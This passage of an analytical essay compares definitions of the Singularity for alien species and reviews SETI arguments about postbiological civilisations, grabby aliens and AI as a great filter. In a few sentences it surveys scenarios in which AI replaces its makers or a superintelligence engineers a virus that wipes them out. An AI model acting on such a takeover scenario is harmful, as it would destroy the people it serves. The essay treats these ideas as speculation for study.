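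Vinge's 1983 wording, "intelligences greater than our own", helps with this problem only when the makers of those intelligences are speaking, because "our" is an *indexical*, a word whose reference changes with the speaker. If a human astronomer announced that aliens had built "intelligences greater than our own", the comparison would be with humans.

In the 1998 discussion by Finney and colleagues, Mike Lorrey held that people at every stage regard themselves as human, and added that they might extend the word to more primitive forms of life if they could communicate with them. On this view, "human" is almost an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it. Vinge's phrase "greater-than-human intelligence" could then stay as it is, since every species would be human in its own eyes. But two species could use the same sentence and mean different things by it, so a definition for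 both has to mention the makers explicitly.

### Four candidates

Let *s* be a species that makes a new mind *m* by technology. *I*(*m*) is the intelligence of that mind, and *N*(*s*) is the natural intelligence of the species, meaning its intelligence without enhancement. *N*(*s*) can refer to the average member, the best member or any other baseline, as long as everyone uses the same one. A Singularity then occurs when *m* meets one of these conditions:

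- **Human-relative:** *I*(*m*) > *N*(humans). The new mind exceeds human intelligence, whoever made it.
- **Creator-relative:** *I*(*m*) > *N*(*s*). The new mind exceeds the natural intelligence of the species that made it.
- **Regional:** *I*(*m*) > *I*(*x*) for every earlier mind *x* in a region *R*. The new mind exceeds every mind that has existed so far on one planet, for example, or in one galaxy.
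- **Self-redesign:** *m* can change its own design so that *I*(*m*) rises. This is an absolute threshold, because it involves no comparison with any other mind.

Rough versions of all four ideas come from the literature, though the notation doesn't. Vinge's 1993 phrase and the "greater-than-human intelligence" in LessWrong's list of meanings are both human-relative as written. When humans are the makers, *N*(*s*) and *N*(humans) are the same, so Vinge didn't need to choose between the human-relative and creator-relative versions.

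Max More came close to the creator-relative idea in his comment for the 1998 debate, where he compared people creating superintelligence with an animal creating "super-animal (i.e. human) intelligence". A chimpanzee that built a mind as intelligent as a person would cause a creator-relative Singularity but not a human-relative one, because the new mind would only equal human intelligence.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) predicts that AI will surpass "biological intelligence" soon after a technological singularity. The quoted phrase could apply to any civilisation. If it means the makers' own intelligence, the comparison is creator-relative. If it means all biological intelligence anywhere, the comparison is closer to the regional version. The prediction isn't strictly a definition, because AI surpasses biological intelligence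 only after the singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* is more clearly regional, since it explains the break in history by saying that humans will no longer be the most intelligent species on the planet.

Self-redesign is the criterion with the most support in recent papers. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) places the singularity at the point where people build a machine that can redesign itself to improve its intelligence. It adds that this intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude, so the definition still uses humans as the standard. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which is about alien minds, describes the Singularity without reference to humans, as the moment when an AI can improve its own intelligence in a runaway fashion.

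### A worked example

Suppose all minds lie on one scale, with humans at 100, and four other species live on separate planets. These numbers are invented.

- **Species A** is naturally at 150 and builds a mind at 120.
- **Species B** is naturally at 60 and builds a mind at 80.
- **Species C** is naturally at 150 and builds a mind at 300.
- **Species D** evolves to 300 without using technology to improve its minds.

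For the regional version, the region is the species' home planet, where it is the most intelligent natural species. For self-redesign, the assumption is that a mind can redesign itself if and only if it is at 200 or above.

| Species | Human-relative | Creator-relative | Regional (home planet) | Self-redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 150 builds 120 | Yes | No | No | No |
| B: 60 builds 80 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
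| C: 150 builds 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: evolves to 300 | No | No | No | No |

Vinge's reason for wanting the concept helps show which verdicts are wrong. He expected superhuman minds to make progress harder to understand than in the past. In the 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that "the creative impetus would not be from us". If we apply the definition to another species, "us" has to mean that species.

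A's machine doesn't take over the creative impetus. A is still more intelligent than anything it has built, just as people are more intelligent than a machine at 80. The human-relative "yes" therefore conflicts with the point of the concept. B's machine, by contrast, may start to produce inventions that nobody on the planet can follow, yet the human-relative verdict is "no" because people 1,000 light years away are more intelligent than the machine.

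If humans were at 70 instead of 100, B's machine would satisfy the human-relative definition, although nothing on B's planet had changed. B's writers would make the same mistake if they defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-B intelligence. Humans would then reach the Singularity by building a machine at 65, even though it would be less intelligent than they are.

Under the self-redesign test, the answer for B is "no". Whether this is also a mistake depends on what one wants to explain. It conflicts with the threshold definition, because B has made a mind better than its own. But for someone interested only in an intelligence explosion, "no" is right, because a machine at 80 that can't improve itself won't start one without help.

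D gets four negative verdicts because nobody used technology to make its members' minds. Without that requirement, D would satisfy the human-relative version. It would also satisfy the regional version, because each record-breaking generation exceeds every earlier mind on the planet. It would still fail the creator-relative version, because it has no creator to surpass. The creator-relative version therefore already excludes natural evolution, while the human-relative and regional versions need a separate clause to exclude it.

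### Problems with regions and self-redesign

The regional version gives the same results as the creator-relative one in the table, but only because the region is a planet with one leading species. If the region is a galaxy containing all four species, and D reached 300 first, none of the three machines counts, because even C's machine only ties with D. C might never learn that D exists on the other side of the galaxy, so C's historians could be wrong about whether their own Singularity had happened.

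A small region causes the opposite problem. As far as anyone knows, Mars has never had any minds. If engineers assembled a rover there and it had any intelligence at all, it might exceed every earlier mind in the region, and its creation would then count as a Singularity. Restricting the region to the makers' home planet avoids this absurd result. But then Good's speculation about ultraintelligent whales matters, because a machine far cleverer than any person wouldn't count if some whale had been cleverer still.

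Self-redesign avoids all these comparisons, but the ability comes in degrees and doesn't depend only on intelligence. A simple program can adjust its own settings and become slightly better at a range of tasks. If it raised its intelligence from 20 to 21 and then stopped, it would have redesigned itself, but nobody would call this a Singularity. Engineers might also build a mind at 300 on hardware that it can't inspect or alter. That mind would fail the self-redesign test even if it out-invented its makers in every field.

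The example sets the ability at 200 for everyone, but in reality A's machine at 120 might be able to rewrite its program while A, at 150, could do very little to its own brains. One could require a large or continuing improvement instead of any improvement, as the 2020 paper does with the word "runaway". This defines the intelligence explosion, which may be a more useful concept for some purposes, but it no longer answers whether a mind better than its makers exists.

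*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes both biological evolution and technology as recursive improvement, because each builds new capabilities on existing ones, and predicts that the singularity will result from such processes. If recursive improvement alone met the definition, the Singularity would have begun with early life. The self-redesign version therefore has to require a mind that changes its own design.

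### Measuring minds that are not human

The example assumes a single scale of intelligence, which is a large assumption. Human-relative comparisons need some way to rank an alien machine against people, and the regional version may require ranking every mind in a galaxy. The creator-relative version requires much less, because it compares a machine only with its makers.

A species that lives in dark water and thinks largely in echoes would probably score near zero on a human intelligence test full of diagrams, and so would its machines. The species' own tests could still show that a machine had become more intelligent than its makers, without anyone having to compare either with humans.

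The two species would still have to mean roughly the same thing by "intelligence". If the echo-thinkers' word for it meant skill at singing, they might say that a Singularity had occurred once they built a good synthesiser. The creator-relative version therefore requires a shared concept of intelligence, but not a shared scale.

Brain size is a poor basis for comparing intelligence across species. In a table of animal brains that Gale and colleagues compiled, African elephants have 207 billion neurons and humans have 86 billion. Bees, with about a million, navigate, communicate and build elaborate nests. Neuron counts also don't apply to a machine without neurons, and an alien brain might not have any either.

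*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) uses a more neutral quantity. It measures complexity by the energy that flows through each unit of mass in a given time, written Φ_m, which works for a star, an animal or a computer. By this measure, some machines already seem more complex than the people who built them.

But energy flow is a poor measure of intelligence. A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or roughly 14 watts per kilogram. A 1,500-watt hairdryer that weighs half a kilogram uses 3,000 watts per kilogram. The measure is free of human bias, but a creator-relative definition based on it would have been met long before anyone built a computer.

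Definitions based on what a mind can achieve are more promising. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which scores an agent's results across many environments, doesn't refer to any species. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, partly to avoid objections to human-centred notions of intelligence. Their definition still requires an exchange rate between time and energy, and a cold, slow species might choose a very different rate than humans would.

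Even with an agreed measure, an observer less intelligent than both minds being compared may be unable to verify how intelligent they are. In *Singularity Levels*, a page from the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, minds have numbered levels, and nobody at a lower level can verify the exact rating of a mind above. The real limit is probably looser. People at 100 could learn a lot about C and its machine by giving both the same problems, provided that people could check the answers.

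### Contact between species

Suppose C's machine, with an intelligence of 300, lands on Earth. Its arrival isn't a Singularity under any of the four definitions, because nobody creates it there, but one must already have happened. Under the human-relative definition, "the" Singularity happened when C built the machine, perhaps a million years ago and long before Vinge predicted it. Adding "by humans" to the definition would preserve his prediction, but then no other species could have a Singularity.

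If members of D landed instead, people might find them just as hard to understand, even though no Singularity need have occurred anywhere. Humans would also no longer be the most intelligent species on the planet, which is the change that Transpolitica emphasises. That change can therefore happen without anyone using technology to create a mind.

After C's machine has landed, people might build a machine of their own at 120. The regional version excludes it, because Earth already has a mind at 300. It is still humanity's Singularity under the creator-relative version. This seems right as a description of what people have achieved, but the achievement might not matter much by then if the visitor already does most of the inventing.

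The creator of an intelligence is harder to identify when one species designs it and another builds it. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot, scientists receive a radio message with instructions for building a computer. They build it, and the computer helps them produce a living being.

Suppose the senders' natural intelligence is 300 and the computer's is 200. The computer is a creator-relative Singularity if its creators are the human builders, because it exceeds them, but not if its creators are the senders, because it falls short of them. Under the human-relative definition, it counts in both cases, which is simpler but leaves out whose achievement the computer is.

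If people only followed the instructions in a message, its senders have the better claim to having created the intelligence. A builder can put up a cathedral without being able to design one. Similarly, people who copied every circuit from the message would not have shown that humans can make minds better than their own. They would have a much stronger claim if the message contained only a general learning method, and they chose the data and worked out how to train the machine. Human AI developers also don't write the mechanisms inside their models, though they choose the methods that form them.

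Such cases resemble the spread of farming. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico. Farming began in Britain later, when migrants brought it from the European mainland, so archaeologists don't count Britain among the places that invented it. Likewise, greater-than-human intelligence would begin on Earth when the scientists switched on the computer, but humans would not have originated it. Independent origin is more relevant than local beginning to a definition about what a species can create.

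A computer helps to create the being in the serial, but the being's existence still depends on the senders' design, so calling the computer the sole creator would leave out most of the explanation. If people also contributed essential ideas, the result would be a joint creation. The most cautious rule for joint creations is that the new mind must be more intelligent than every species that contributed essentially to the design. Otherwise, if humans at 100 and B at 60 built a machine at 70 together, B could claim a Singularity even though the machine was well below the human level.

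An alien machine might also enhance people directly. Suppose C's machine raises a group of willing humans from 100 to 150. This satisfies the human-relative version, because technology has produced minds above the human level. It doesn't satisfy the creator-relative version, because the enhanced people exceed neither the machine, at 300, nor the C species, at 150. The humans aren't the creators here, since they only agreed to the treatment.

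This is probably the most awkward result of the creator-relative version. Few events could matter more to the people involved, whose unenhanced relatives might soon be unable to follow their thinking. The human-relative version describes that change better. But C's machine has created nothing more intelligent than its makers, so the event shows only what C could already do.

The enhanced humans might then build a machine at 140. Like A's disappointing machine at 120, it would be less intelligent than its makers, even though it would exceed the natural human level of 100. Using the natural level as the baseline gives the wrong result here. The definition specifies "natural" intelligence because humans who enhanced themselves would otherwise keep raising their own baseline. When outsiders have done the enhancing, it is fairer to require the machine to exceed its makers' actual intelligence,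 which is 150 in this case.

### One Singularity or many

Yudkowsky was already using the plural in his comment for the 1998 debate, where he described Singularities as events that other species also go through. In a 1999 mailing-list post about the apparent absence of aliens, he wrote, "Don't tell me they *all* had Singularities." He thought some species, such as hive minds, might have the discipline to avoid one. In July 2001, he again used "Singularities" for the different outcomes that alien species might reach. He did not state a creator-relative definition in any of these texts, but they make most sense if each species has its own threshold to cross.

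In another exchange that month, Michael Butler defined "a" singularity as a time when everything seems to happen at once and the rate of change becomes incalculable. J. R. Molloy replied that Yudkowsky instead defined it as the point when AI exceeds the intelligence of the smartest humans. Butler's definition belongs to the acceleration reading, which also allows the plural, because one species could have several singularities without making any new minds.

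A contributor to a wiki page called *The Singularity* objected that speaking of "the" singularity is "pretty us-centric", because the transition from non-life to life, for example, seemed just as profound. The 2014 paper on cosmology similarly calls the technological singularity only one of many notable events in natural history. But both objections concern the event's importance, and neither gives a reason to count the origin of life as the creation of a mind. The objection from other species is simpler, because if C and humans each make minds better than their own, there are two events of the same kind.

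The creator-relative version may also allow far too many singularities. Chalmers (2016) imagines a greater-than-human machine that takes two years of its own time to build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and so on indefinitely. If the first machine runs at human speed, each step takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 scenario. Ten steps then take just under four years and produce a machine about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first.

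If "creator" means the immediate maker, each of those ten machines is a new Singularity, most of them occur within the last few months, and the word becomes nearly useless. The definition's reference to the makers' *natural* intelligence doesn't settle what "creator" means, because a machine has no natural intelligence in the sense that an evolved species does.

Orion's Arm reduces the number of Singularities by counting only great leaps. Its first singularity separates ordinary minds from ones that can solve problems no ordinary mind can. Each later singularity marks a barrier that better hardware alone can't cross, and some characters believe the series continues indefinitely. Smaller improvements count as fractions of a level. Under this rule, Chalmers's 10% steps might add up to one new Singularity, or to none. The rule works in fiction because the writers decide where the barriers are,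 but there is no evidence that real intelligence has such barriers or that different species would meet them at the same levels.

A simpler solution is to count one Singularity per *lineage*. A lineage consists of a founding species *f*, everything it makes, everything those creations make, and so on. Its Singularity is the first mind *m* made within it that exceeds the founders' natural intelligence, so that *I*(*m*) > *N*(*f*). All of Chalmers's machines then belong to the human lineage, and only the first greater-than-human mind counts as its Singularity.

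The restated definition also fits the world imagined in Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence Among the Stars* (2010), where machines have replaced the non-human civilisation that built their earliest ancestors. The present machines might know almost nothing about those builders, but the Singularity would still have happened when an early machine first surpassed them in intelligence. Later improvements to the machines' design wouldn't count as new Singularities.

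If C's machines gave humans the decisive design for a better mind, that mind would have ancestors in both the human lineage and C's. One could apply the test of independent origin and treat the mind as a continuation of C's lineage, unless humans had supplied essential parts of the design. Some cases would be borderline, as when historians ask whether a country invented a technology or borrowed it.

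In a stranger case, C's machines design a biological species with an intelligence of 50, leave it on an empty planet, and never return. After a million years, its members know nothing of C and build a machine with an intelligence of 70 without help. Strictly, they belong to C's lineage, which had its Singularity long ago. It would be more reasonable to treat them as founders of a new lineage, because they worked out for themselves how to make minds better than their own. Their million years of independence matter more here than whether their first ancestors evolved or were designed.

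## What research on extraterrestrial intelligence assumes about alien Singularities

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signs of alien technology, mainly radio signals and laser flashes. After more than sixty years, astronomers have found none. Many of them expect any aliens they find to be machines, because a species that invents radio will probably soon invent its successors. Researchers call a civilisation *postbiological* if its dominant minds are artificial.

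Writers on SETI usually assume that becoming postbiological involves a Singularity, but either can happen without the other. A species could become postbiological by copying its members' minds into computers without improving those minds. Another could double its intelligence by gene editing and remain entirely biological.

### Dick's postbiological universe

The most careful argument comes from Steven Dick, a historian of science who became NASA's chief historian. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, started from three premises:

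- Intelligence could have arisen in our galaxy 4 to 5 billion years ago, so some civilisations may be billions of years old.
- A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
- In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

The third premise rests on what Dick called the *Intelligence Principle*. It holds that the drive to preserve and increase intelligence shapes cultures more than anything else, and that societies will raise their intelligence whenever they can. A society that refuses risks losing to competitors that don't. He inferred that a civilisation more than 1,000 years into its computer age is almost certainly postbiological, perhaps after a period of human–machine hybrids.

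He also estimated that only one civilisation in a million is biological, by dividing a biological phase of a thousand years by a lifetime of a billion years. The estimate depends heavily on the lifetime, and would be one in ten if civilisations lasted only 10,000 years.

Most of his conclusion would still hold if a few civilisations lasted a very long time. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise at different times, of which 999 collapse after 500 years and one becomes postbiological and lasts a billion years. The postbiological one accounts for about 1,999 of every 2,000 years in their combined lifetimes. So most alien civilisations that exist now could be artificial even if hardly any species reaches a Singularity.

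The Intelligence Principle is the weakest step. Dick conceded that there is no widely accepted theory of how culture evolves, so he extrapolated from current trends on Earth. The argument from competition also assumes that a species has rivals, and one under a single government might ban AI. Dick thought such objections might lose their force over time. A simple calculation supports this. If a ban has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, although this assumes that the yearly risk never falls.

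The principle is about societies improving on their own intelligence, so it needs only the creator-relative definition. Dick's conclusions for SETI also need the human-relative one, because he expected machines so much more intelligent than humans that they might be unwilling or unable to talk to us. The premise about age connects the two definitions, because a species less intelligent than humans might build machines that are also less intelligent than humans, but those machines would have a billion years to improve.

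### From radio to thinking machines

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, bases his argument on timing. Gizmodo quotes his estimate that a civilisation with radio is within 50 years of computers, and then probably another 50 to 100 years from AI. That makes 100 to 150 years in all. Marketplace (2010) reported a looser figure from him of a few hundred years, "at least if we're any example".

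Radio astronomers can't detect a species before it invents radio. If a civilisation lasts a million years after inventing radio and is biological for only the first 150, the chance of detecting it while it is still biological is about 1 in 6,700.

The first half of the timetable fits Earth, where radio dates from the 1890s and electronic computers from the 1940s. There is some reason to expect a similar gap elsewhere, because engineers built early electronic computers from vacuum tubes, which they already used to amplify radio signals. There is no such specific link between computers and artificial minds, and the second half of the timetable is not yet complete on Earth.

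Shostak's conclusion doesn't strictly require a Singularity. Smithsonian Magazine mentions scientists who think machines can become only as smart as their designers. If they are right, no species will reach a creator-relative Singularity by building a machine. But machines only as smart as their designers could still outlast them and survive in places where the designers would die.

His argument does depend on the machines replacing their makers. *Electronic E.T.* reports that he compares this to putting an engine in a horse to make it faster, then getting rid of the horse and building a Maserati. But horses still exist, and a biological species might also keep broadcasting after building better minds.

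The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar argument, which she calls the "short window observation". By the time a society can transmit radio signals, it is probably close to upgrading its own biology. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) concluded that the most sophisticated alien civilisations will be postbiological and will tend to be superintelligent, meaning they can exceed the best human level in every field, including social skills.

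This human-relative definition sets a very demanding baseline and suits aliens badly. An alien machine that had never met a person might be bad at comforting a human child, and it would then fail the test even if it surpassed its makers at everything and humans at all the sciences. The creator-relative definition would avoid this problem. It also fits her interest in biologically inspired superintelligences, which *Alien Minds* singles out as especially important. If a machine's design draws on its makers' brains, studying the makers is the natural way to start working out how it thinks.

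### The limits of organic brains

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio reached much the same conclusion from biology. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and human brains may already be close to those limits. Computers don't have these limits, so they should eventually become far more intelligent than any organic brain. Rees and Livio suggested that this might take only another century or two on Earth, and that the machines could then last for billions of years. If aliens developed in the same way, we would be very unlikely to find them during their short organic phase.

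Schneider made a similar comparison in Nautilus, writing that a superintelligent AI could turn all the matter in the galaxy into a computer. But machines have physical limits too. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a computer of that size would take a very long time to coordinate its distant parts.

The weakest step is to treat the limits of human brains as limits on all organic brains. For example, a human baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but aliens may not have this constraint. If organic brains do have roughly the same limit everywhere, and all technological species come close to it, the choice between definitions matters much less, because a machine that far exceeded its makers would also exceed humans.

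Gale and colleagues inferred from progress in computing that the Singularity will eventually arrive on Earth, and so could already have arrived on older worlds. But their comparison of animal brains suggests that programming matters at least as much as size, so growth in computing power is weak evidence that machines will overtake their makers, on Earth or elsewhere.

They also considered where such machines might live. Electronics often work best in cold, dry conditions, so the machines might prefer space to a planet's surface. The machines might park at Lagrangian points, where the combined gravity of two bodies lets a spacecraft hold its position with little fuel. Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes photographed such points near the Earth and the Moon and reported in 1980 that they had found no alien objects.

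### Generalising from one unfinished case

All these arguments are modelled on Earth. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, Charbonneau (2024) argues that SETI researchers have repeatedly projected worries about human technology onto aliens. The field developed during the nuclear arms race, and its founders asked whether technical civilisations soon destroy themselves. At a 1971 conference, one astronomer proposed exploding the combined American and Soviet arsenals far from Earth as a signal to other worlds. At a 2022 symposium, researchers discussed looking for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of distant planets.

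Worry about AI, however, dates back to at least 1965, when the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned that creating artificial intelligent beings might cause a crisis fatal to a civilisation. A forecast that begins as a projection of human concerns can also still be correct. But the history shows that researchers' ideas about alien AI come largely from thinking about our own, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

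Even a completed Singularity on Earth would tell us little about how common Singularities are among technological species, beyond making a very low frequency less likely. Suppose we start by treating every possible frequency, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. If humans then create a greater-than-human mind, Bayes' theorem gives a 95% chance that the true frequency is between 16% and 99%.

### Too strange to notice, or not there

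The *Fermi paradox* is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time to reach us. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If intelligence first arose in the galaxy 4 billion years ago, there has been time for 20,000 crossings. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler concluded that other civilisations don't exist.

Vinge thought the Singularity might explain why we have not heard from alien civilisations. In a mid-1990s interview reproduced in Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that civilisations might exterminate themselves or become "so weird there's no way to interact with them". He had come to take the second theory more seriously because he could see humans becoming weird.

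He didn't hold this view for long. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, he wrote that intelligence as a "self-lethal adaptation" would explain the paradox better than the Singularity. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he called the silence of space and the Singularity almost duals, one a mystery about distant places and the other about the near future. In McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), he said he had no idea why we see no aliens.

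The argument that alien minds are too strange for us to recognise depends on the horizon reading, because a mind could be greater than ours and still be easy to recognise. Rees and Livio gave a plausible example of how we might miss one. Compression makes efficient signals look like noise, so an engineer who knew only AM radio might have trouble decoding a modern wireless link. But we could still detect something we didn't understand, just as a cat can feel that a power station's pipes are warm without knowing what the station is for.

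Gale and colleagues suggested that civilisations past the Singularity might communicate by quantum entanglement, which we couldn't detect. As stated, this doesn't work, because entanglement alone can't carry a message. Even in quantum teleportation, the sender also has to transmit ordinary information, for instance by radio or laser. We would find it hard to notice a narrow laser beam aimed at someone else, but a civilisation could build a laser without having reached the Singularity.

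Bostrom rejected Vinge's explanation in his comment for the 1998 debate. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason there, but in later work he argued that more matter and energy help with almost any goal. If he is right, the silence is evidence that no superintelligence arose in our galaxy long ago. It is not evidence against every Singularity, since a machine slightly more intelligent than its makers might be unable to build a starship.

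Rees and Livio doubted that the machines would expand at all. They thought posthuman evolution would not involve natural selection, so electronic minds might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. This is probably too optimistic, because natural selection requires only copying, variation, and differences in how many copies survive. If one machine in a thousand sends out copies that do the same, its descendants could eventually outnumber the contemplative ones.

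### Going inward or spreading out

The futurist John Smart's *transcension hypothesis*, published in 2012, holds that no civilisation would expand, because advanced minds move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing and end up in something like a black hole, out of our sight. He cited the trend of human technology doing more and more with less space and energy. If he is right, a civilisation's stray radio signals will fade as it advances.

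Smart relied on the trend towards smaller chips, but people have used those chips to fill larger and larger data centres. His hypothesis also requires every advanced civilisation to turn inward, since one exception could fill the galaxy with probes. He answered that transcension is a universal developmental process, much as every healthy tadpole turns into a frog. But biologists know this about frogs from watching many tadpoles, and nobody has watched a civilisation transcend. The hypothesis also assumes much more than the threshold definition does.

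Hanson drew the opposite conclusion. In 2021 he and three colleagues published a model of *grabby aliens*, civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Hanson and his colleagues argued that humans have appeared surprisingly early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so if life can arise around them, most advanced life should appear far in the future. Grabby aliens would explain why humans are early, because they will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for later civilisations.

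On this account, we don't see grabby civilisations because they expand nearly as fast as light. If one sets out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light, we first see it after a billion years, and its ships arrive about 110 million years later. If it travelled at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years of warning. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

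The premise that humans are early is open to doubt, because small stars often have violent flares that may make their planets uninhabitable. The model also leaves out intelligence, so a civilisation of ordinary biological minds with good starships would count as grabby, but a superhuman machine that never expanded would not.

Hanson and his colleagues estimated from their model that, for even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become grabby. So if Singularities usually lead to expansion, either they are very rare or there are hardly any other civilisations to have them.

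### AI as the great filter

A *great filter* is a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI may be this barrier. He assumed that every technical civilisation develops AI early, and that AI progresses much faster than the settlement of other planets. A disaster on the home planet would then leave no survivors elsewhere. He put the lifetime of a communicating civilisation at 100 to 200 years.

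Garrett combined this with the *Drake equation*, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy, *N*, by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime, *L*. He took the astronomical terms to be about 0.1 a year and the chance of life, intelligence and technology together to be about 0.1:

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*

With *L* at 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has one or two such civilisations at any time, which fits the silence. But the second 0.1 is an optimistic guess, and he noted that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If that chance is one in a million, *N* is only 0.1 even when civilisations last a million years, so explaining the silence requires no filter after the invention of radio.

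A more serious problem is that a machine that killed its makers would still be there. Garrett wrote that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. To explain the silence, the filter must also remove the machines. It does in one of his scenarios, where AI in weapons systems starts a nuclear war before superintelligence exists, preventing the Singularity. In another, a superintelligence engineers a virus that wipes out its makers. The Singularity has then already happened, and something else must explain why the superintelligence stays quiet.

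A year later he offered a very different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposed that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but soon move on to technologies that we can't detect. He called this a "transcendence filter". He used the same equation with the same values, but replaced the civilisation's lifetime with its *detection window*, the time for which our instruments could notice it:

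τ = ln(*K*_max / *K*_min) / α

Here *K*_min is the lowest level of technology that we could detect, *K*_max is the highest, and α is the rate of exponential growth. He guessed that *K*_max is a million times *K*_min, which is about 20 doublings. The window then lasts about 2,000 years if technology doubles every 100 years, 100 years if it doubles every 5 years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. The growth rate matters more than the guess of a million, since raising the million to a trillion only doubles the window.

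Earth's own radio signals give the idea some support. Garrett (2026) points out in *SETI's blind spot* that a few powerful narrowband transmitters dominated these signals from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, people have switched to huge numbers of weak, broadband digital devices. Most SETI projects still look for the older kind of signal.

The formula rests on the assumption that technology becomes invisible above a certain level. This may be true of radio, but any machine that uses energy gives off waste heat, and a larger civilisation would probably give off more. Garrett recommends searching for this heat because it doesn't depend on the particular technology. He also acknowledges that growth may level off, or that automatic beacons may outlive their builders, and either could make the window much longer. So he goes too far in treating the silence as evidence of a great technological gap,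 since a galaxy with no one else in it would be just as silent.

### What the silence can and cannot show

Garrett's two explanations give the same answer, one or two detectable civilisations, from opposite stories. In the first, AI destroys nearly everyone. In the second, civilisations flourish out of sight. The silence can't decide between them, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

- **T** is the number of technological species that arose near enough and early enough for us to have seen signs of them by now.
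- **f** is the fraction of them that have a Singularity.
- **v** is the chance that a Singularity leaves signs that our searches would have found.

If *T* species develop independently, a fraction *f* of them have Singularities, and a fraction *v* of Singularities are visible, the chance that we see no sign of any Singularity is (1 − *fv*)^*T*. With 10,000 species, this chance is about 41% if 90% of species have Singularities and only 1 Singularity in 10,000 is visible. It is still about 41% if only 1 species in 10,000 has a Singularity and 90% of Singularities are visible, although Singularities are then 9,000 times rarer.

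The silence does rule out some combinations. If 1,000 nearby species had Singularities and each had a 1% chance of leaving signs that we would have noticed, the chance of finding nothing would be about 1 in 23,000. Silence becomes unlikely once *T* × *f* × *v* exceeds about 3. It is therefore strong evidence against many highly visible Singularities, but almost no evidence against many quiet ones. If *T* is zero, it is no evidence about *f*, because no species could have had a Singularity.

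Searches for waste heat have produced the firmest limits. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that infrared observations of about 100,000 galaxies showed none in which a civilisation appeared to be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. This is evidence against the idea that superintelligences commonly take over entire galaxies and use nearly all their light, but the search could easily have missed a machine that used the light of a single star.

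Finding aliens wouldn't settle how common Singularities are either. Civilisations that advance slowly stay detectable for longer, so searches will tend to find them first, as Garrett noted. The first civilisation we discover might therefore never have had a Singularity, even if most civilisations do.

A signal from a machine would not prove that its makers had a Singularity, because an automatic beacon could send a signal without being intelligent. If the machine solved problems that no human could, it would probably meet the human-relative definition, provided that someone had built it. To apply the creator-relative definition, we would also have to find out how intelligent its makers were, and they might have died out a billion years ago.
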